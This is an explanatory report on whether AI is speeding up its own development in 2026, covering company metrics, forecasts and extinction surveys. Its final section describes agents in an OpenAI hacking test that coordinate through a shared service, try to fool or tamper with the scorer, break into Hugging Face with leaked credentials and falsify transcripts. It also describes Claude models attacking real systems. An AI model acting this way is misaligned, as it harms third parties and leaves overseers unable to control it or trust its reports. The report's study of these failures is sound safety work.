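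Bottlenecks can also make an acceleration short-lived. If a piece of software already uses half of what the hardware can deliver, an AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model. Progress would then surge until the parts of research that AI had not improved slowed it down.

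### What the companies measure

The most quoted figure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This share doesn't measure how hard the code was to write or how much it mattered. Research also involves experiments and decisions, which a company could still have to wait for even if it automated all its coding.

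In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, with none at AL5.

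Claude leading 26% of the work does not mean that research goes 26% faster or that Claude has replaced 26% of the staff. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, but it can't be calculated from the index.

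Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI-generated work, and that the industry has no standard method. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to result only from how the models rated the work, but outsiders can't check it.

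OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its own goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition doesn't require the system to usually succeed. OpenAI's agents succeeded at fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in its October figures, and over half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks in its September report needed at least one human intervention.

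According to the same report, by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. These figures measure what goes into research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a lot too. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

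OpenAI said success rates on real research tasks had generally risen between January and July, but Naam read the same data as flat. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks later doubled, which makes his reading harder to defend, although that figure also comes from OpenAI.

These companies measured all of their figures themselves, and the figures tend to be bigger the further they are from finished research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a company survey, they estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. METR found that progress on Anthropic's internal index had become 1.9 times as fast. The three numbers aren't strictly comparable because they cover different periods, but they fit the gap between coding and software releases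 in the wider economy.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR thought an earlier Anthropic staff survey was weak evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Another reason was that METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

### How much faster Anthropic has become

Amodei put no number on "drastically faster". In the same month, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, found no sustained doubling of the company's pace due to AI. The chief executive and his company seem to have contradicted each other.

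Both claims can be true. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess, from its examination of Anthropic, that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A 1.9-fold pace is a 90% increase, and 80% of that is 72%, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Someone inside the company could fairly call that drastic, though it is less than a doubling. Amodei was also describing only a few months, which is a short time to show that a change is sustained.

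The fit is only approximate, however. METR's confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so with the same 80% share the effect of AI could be from 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold, and the 80% is a guess. METR also dated the acceleration to late 2025, while Amodei dated his to the summer of 2026, so they may be describing different changes. The evidence doesn't support reading "drastically" as five or ten times faster.

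Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025, and concludes that the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But Anthropic's June definition described full recursive self-improvement, and a company can double its pace with people still in charge of the research.

Something other than AI assistance may also have caused the acceleration. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview might have come from the model's larger size, in which case it could be temporary, or that Anthropic might tune its models to its internal benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it measured, which counts against the first explanation but leaves the second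 open.

The choice of index also matters. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the upper end. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, because coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop. The difference also means that other abilities could still be improving at the old rate even if Anthropic's index shows a real acceleration.

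Release dates are a worse guide than either index, because companies decide how much improvement goes into each release. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7 on the Epoch index, while GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5. The economist Samuel Hammond has predicted that models will improve almost daily. That may happen, but more frequent releases would not show that the loop was getting stronger. A developer that kept to the recent pace of about 14 points a year and released a model every day would gain about 0.04 points each time.

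### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI improvements already speed up AI research enough to sustain further improvement. They estimated that this would require each extra point on the Epoch index to make research about 15% more productive.

The reasoning is that algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability, has roughly tripled each year, and so have research inputs such as staff and chips. Over the long run, then, 1% more research effort has produced about 1% more efficiency. Data on past models suggest that 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the index, so 15% more adds about one point. If each point makes research 15% more productive, it eventually leads to another point, and the process can continue without extra staff or chips.

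To estimate the real figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and used the fourfold improvement that Anthropic's engineers reported more recently. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below 15%, so they judged that the loop does not yet sustain itself.

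The 9% is generous. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. The loop would then have to be roughly four to seven times stronger. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam similarly estimates that it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger. But not all the workers METR surveyed were researchers at frontier developers, and the most recent points on the index have probably helped research more than the average point since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

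Their 15% threshold is also sensitive to a disputed input, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. One estimate in their paper is tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be past it. But the tenfold figure fits badly with the rest of the model. Combined with training compute that grows four- or fivefold a year, it implies that the Epoch index should rise about 25 points a year, far more than the actual 14. Threefold growth implies about 17.

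The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. According to Noahpinion's summary, they found that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

None of this contradicts METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's work. A tool can make research 1.7 times as fast without causing it to keep accelerating. Showing that the loop sustains itself would require evidence that each new model speeds up research enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of making progress, and the companies have not published the data for that. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much frontier developers spend running AI for their own research.

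### Whether agents can do the research themselves

The bottleneck argument depends heavily on which work AI leaves to people. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of AI credits and computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed what the agent wrote as they would a conference submission.

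The agents did all the engineering without human help. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas, much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their AI budget. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the study.

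Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS reviewed the same papers twice, about half of those accepted the first time would have been rejected the second time. Scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 from experts who were confident in their judgement are still clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They have not reported results for GPT-6 Astra or later models, so the study describes agents from mid-2026.

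Some evidence from Anthropic points the other way. Favaro and Clark compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at decision points in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But choosing well at a single point is easier than running a project for a week, where an agent has to notice when its whole approach has failed, so an agent could beat people at most individual decisions and still produce an unpublishable paper.

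The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects this gap to close suddenly. According to Noahpinion, he compares AI research with mathematics, where models went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. He thinks both fields have plenty of discoveries that are easy for something with enormous persistence. The comparison works best for parts of AI research with a clear score, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, where agents have already beaten human experts. It works less well for deciding which question to ask or when to abandon an approach, because judging a new training method may take weeks of expensive experiments.

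## What experts forecast and why they disagree

Patel predicts a sudden jump but gives no date. Among forecasters who do, the dates for AI that can do most human work range from 2027 to the end of the century. Much of that spread comes from forecasters answering different questions.

### Dates for general AI

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before GPT-5 was released. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them.

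The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2042 of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date had been 2061 in the 2016 forecast, 2059 in the 2022 forecast and 2047 in the 2023 forecast. But when AI Impacts asked for the year every occupation would be automatable, the answer was 2098.

That 56-year gap is hard to defend. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains a similar gap in the 2023 survey by saying that full automation also requires deploying the machines in the economy. But AI Impacts asked when machines could do the jobs, not when employers would hand them over. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi suspected that respondents had not thought very hard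 about what a world with such machines would be like.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually good record of predicting events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked the panel how likely it was that most of its members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and in which year they would reach that agreement if they did. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets two conditions for AGI.

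- A commercially available system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

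The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives at some point, a condition that is easy to forget when quoting it. With an 80% chance of AGI this century and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. That chance would reach 50% some years later, in the late 2050s if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because medians from different people don't combine exactly.

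The panellists were also predicting one another's opinions, which is not quite the same as predicting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute had the same problem with an earlier question. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, it revised a report after critics objected that it had treated guesses about other panellists' answers as ordinary probabilities.

In late July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, put the arrival of "weakly general AI" in August 2028. About 1,900 put the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The second date is four years later because that question uses a stricter definition.

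The AI Futures Project, a small group, gives some of the earliest dates. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research within about two years. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers with no AI.

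| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can replace a company's AI researchers | 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
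| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Every occupation is automatable | 2098 |

Someone could consistently accept both the first and last dates, for example if they think AI research is much easier to automate than plumbing. But they would have to explain why superhuman AI researchers would take 71 years to build a robot that can do plumbing.

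### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI systems a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did so, and the experts gave them 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). One such miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will sometimes see a 2.3% event happen.

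The misses continued in the spring 2026 survey, though. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the three groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. (Naam's figure for the same model was 4 hours.) The median expert also gave AI a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach eight hours in less than six months.

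Mathematics may supply another example. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, is sound, this happened 14 years before the deadline. The experts had thought it more likely than not, so if they were wrong, they were wrong about the timing.

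People much closer to the subject also underestimated the pace of progress. Early in 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but in November METR reported about a working week. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

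The title of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* misled people, at least for a while, about what the team believed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a team member, explained that 2027 was lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely, but his median had already moved to 2028. The others had later medians. The writer suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed.

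By December 2025, AI Futures Project had a new model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quotes an admission that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, some newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the mode of the old forecast with the median of the new one.

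The forecasts then moved back to earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that companies would rather keep than all their human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 that quarter. After METR's report on Anthropic, Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if METR is right, AI is now speeding up research about five months ahead of the scenario. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration roughly a 4% chance.

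It is too early to conclude that the fast forecasters were right. Their most important prediction is about 2027, and thezvi still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year at somewhat under 50%. The new forecasts also rest heavily on METR's report, as the group acknowledges. Ten people shortening their timelines after reading the same report is much weaker evidence than ten people reaching the same date independently.

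### The chance of extinction

AI Impacts also asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. In December 2024 the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

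The median is the middle respondent's estimate, not a calculation of the risk. It isn't a consensus either, since almost half of respondents gave less than 10%. The general question had no deadline and covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. Scher nevertheless told TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all".

The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% a year later, but this doesn't mean that researchers became twice as worried. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a few changed minds can move the median that far. The share giving at least 10% had already been between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording. When two versions of the question produced different medians in the 2022 survey, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) suggested that this might just be because different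 people had answered them.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks the wording is a bigger problem. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that AI Impacts asked many of its 2023 questions from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. He declined to take part after reading the questions, which shows how such a survey can lose sceptics.

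Only about one in ten people invited to AI Impacts' survey replied in 2024. Suppose that 30% of everyone invited would have given a risk of at least 10%. For that share to reach 51% among respondents, the more worried researchers would have had to be about 2.4 times as likely to reply as the rest. With such a low response rate this is possible, but nobody has shown that it happened. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate its method because of misunderstandings. The sample also probably includes too few people from frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. It is unclear whether including more of them would raise or lower the median.

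Researchers look much less worried when asked an open question. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, Portfolio reported. The two results are compatible, because a person can see a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about something happening now. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

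Well-known individuals often give higher estimates, with conditions that people usually leave out when repeating them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which would end about six years sooner. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

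Averaging these numbers would be meaningless, since they cover different periods and assume different policies. The people who offer them are also not a random sample. Irving gave his estimate in an interview series by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which found its subjects through its own contacts. Palisade acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview and that members of safety teams are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that "nobody knows how to estimate it", International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reported.

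### What the disagreement is about

In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI risk to find out why they disagreed. The worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Neither group's forecasts changed much during the study, and participants expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

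The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. This suggests that much of the dispute is about how soon the danger comes. But the thousand-year question also counted large falls in population or wellbeing, so its answers can't be compared directly with those about existential catastrophe.

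A pilot study by METR and the same institute better isolated one cause of disagreement. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). When both groups then assumed that AI had beaten human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median became 20.5% and the superforecasters' became 18%, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025).

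So most of the gap came from disagreement over whether AI would acquire that ability, and little from disagreement over what would happen afterwards. Eighteen people are too few to say this about experts in general. Even assuming AI had the ability, both groups thought such an acceleration unlikely, presumably because they expected the bottlenecks described in the previous section to matter.

Some experts may disagree because they know different arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025 and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to preserve themselves and acquire resources (Intelligibberish, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*, 2026). The least worried experts knew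 the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to read them, and a one-time survey can't separate the two effects.

Forecasts also vary with where researchers work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier developers. Researchers at these companies see unreleased models, so they may know more. People who expect explosive growth may also be keener to work where they think it will start.

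Forecasts would still be quite uncertain even if the experts all agreed. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Does it all come down to speed?

thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, claims that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually come down to how fast people expect progress to be and what they expect future AI to be able to do. These are two claims, and the second does a lot of the work. People could agree on every date in the table above and still disagree about whether the resulting systems could overpower humanity. He also grants that people differ about how dangerous a given capability is, which interventions would work and how to weigh competing values.

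In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which transformed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products and getting people to use them. They expect adoption to be slow because organisations change slowly and are careful where mistakes are dangerous. They want policy to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted companies, partly because that would concentrate power.

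Their position depends partly on how fast they expect AI to advance. If they expected superintelligence in 2027, they would probably want other policies. Rapid progress on benchmarks doesn't refute their forecast, because it is mostly about adoption, and the modest use of AI by American firms fits it well. They would still object to concentrated power even if progress were very fast, and might object more strongly.

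But slow adoption offers less protection against AI that automates AI research, because a frontier developer can use its own models the day it finishes training them, without waiting for hospitals and insurers to change how they work. Wide adoption also wasn't necessary for OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, which they did from inside an evaluation.

The policy writer Dean Ball and Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) both take rapid progress seriously, but they disagree about how much effort a good outcome will take. Ball signed the July letter on pacing and says he has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate that would still be much faster than today's. Mowshowitz also wants companies and governments to prepare to limit the pace. Yet Ball believes that "with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well", while Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence would probably require an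 extraordinary effort.

Mowshowitz says this is because Ball doesn't expect superintelligence to take the form Mowshowitz expects. In his own explanation, Ball stresses that humanity has come through many transformations and is stronger than ever. If both accounts are right, the two men agree on the next step but disagree about what AI will become and how well societies cope.

Surveys also show no simple link between the risk researchers see and the policies they favour. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2024, about half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. But when asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a newer survey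 in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers may have changed their minds after the events of 2026, but the surveys also asked different questions.

Irving and Mowshowitz both expect fast progress and think the danger is grave. After the Hugging Face attack, Irving concluded that it was irrational for anyone at a frontier developer to keep improving capabilities, because one company that stopped would make it easier for the others to follow. Mowshowitz wasn't yet willing to draw that conclusion. Much of their disagreement is about how rivals would react if one company stopped alone, and a better forecast of AI progress would not settle that.

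## What the incidents of 2026 showed about existing safeguards

The attack on Hugging Face, which led Irving to that view, got past most of the protections frontier developers relied on. Developers had four main kinds at the start of 2026.

Developers trained models to behave as intended, for example to refuse dangerous requests and stay within a task. They ran risky tests in sandboxes, which are virtual computers with little or no connection to other systems. They monitored what models did and sometimes also the chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. Finally, they set thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stricter measures would apply. (In its safety roadmap, Anthropic uses "safeguards" more narrowly, for measures against dangerous use, and lists alignment separately.)

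To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, a company has to test what the model can do with some protections other than the sandbox switched off. Nobody yet knows how capable the model is at that point, so safety during the test depends mostly on the sandbox.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software and a specific flaw in it, and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and the safety group Redwood Research. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that 30–40% of the target programs probably can't be exploited in the intended way.

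OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and intended each to work alone. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for others through a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents joined in and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 95% of these agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Of the tasks that the agents discussed, 93% were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

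Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned full marks, but they had read the paper describing the test and wrongly concluded, in their written reasoning, that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. So they began looking for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it.

Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records showing how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and over the next three days about 700 agents helped break into the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of the company's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories, OpenAI reported, but none of this raised their scores.

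Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but took part anyway. One hesitated until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined.

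Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, through automated monitoring that uses language models to sort through security signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous AI attacker whose owner was unknown. The company had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but safety filters meant to prevent misuse blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. It used an open-weight model instead.

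OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. By that day the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described many earlier signs. Agents began leaving each other notes during training in May, and later that month an internal team saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. They advised that the run could continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the shared service. It closed the holes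 it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents built their new message board the next day.

### What OpenAI and METR concluded

OpenAI blamed both the models' behaviour and its own precautions. It identified four patterns of misalignment: cheating for higher scores, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. Cheating and unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training had reinforced the cheating.

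The agents also ran without the instructions, filters and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. The company had chain-of-thought monitors on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

That is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about their plans. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, and someone also has to act on an alert, a step that failed on 27 June. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

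For METR's investigation into what the agents did and why, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They concluded that the agents cooperated on projects that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have completed. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false records of what an agent had done. The falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But people rely on the same transcripts, so a method that fools the scorer could also fool them. The agents did not seem to be trying to disguise their chain of thought, which helps monitors that read it, at least for now.

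The investigation had serious limits. The three investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered some of the attackers. They noticed no lies from Sol but were not confident they would have noticed any. OpenAI chose the dates they examined and could redact non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their agreement also excluded how well the safeguards worked and how training had produced the behaviour, so OpenAI's account of both remains unconfirmed.

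### The other incidents

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

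The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, and carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems.
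- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits the research model fairly well but fits Opus 4.7 badly. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of "misalignment of this severity". The earliest incident dated from April, and in a letter, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar objected that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it.

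On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with live internet access. One model took 17 such actions and another took 2. Claude Mythos 5 was among the models involved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 ran without its cyber safeguards and was deliberately given internet access, so a sandbox failure can't explain its actions.

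Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training afterwards, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune.

### Carelessness or misaligned goals

The incidents can be read as ordinary security failures. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses gaps in monitoring and governance. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to calling the agents a civilisation or a conspiracy, because such words suggest sentience and draw attention away from OpenAI's failures. She sees inadequate safeguards as the real danger.

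OpenAI connected agents with hacking skills to a shared service, gave some of them tasks they could never complete, left its best monitors off, and let a suspicious run continue. Fixing any one of these problems might have prevented the breach.

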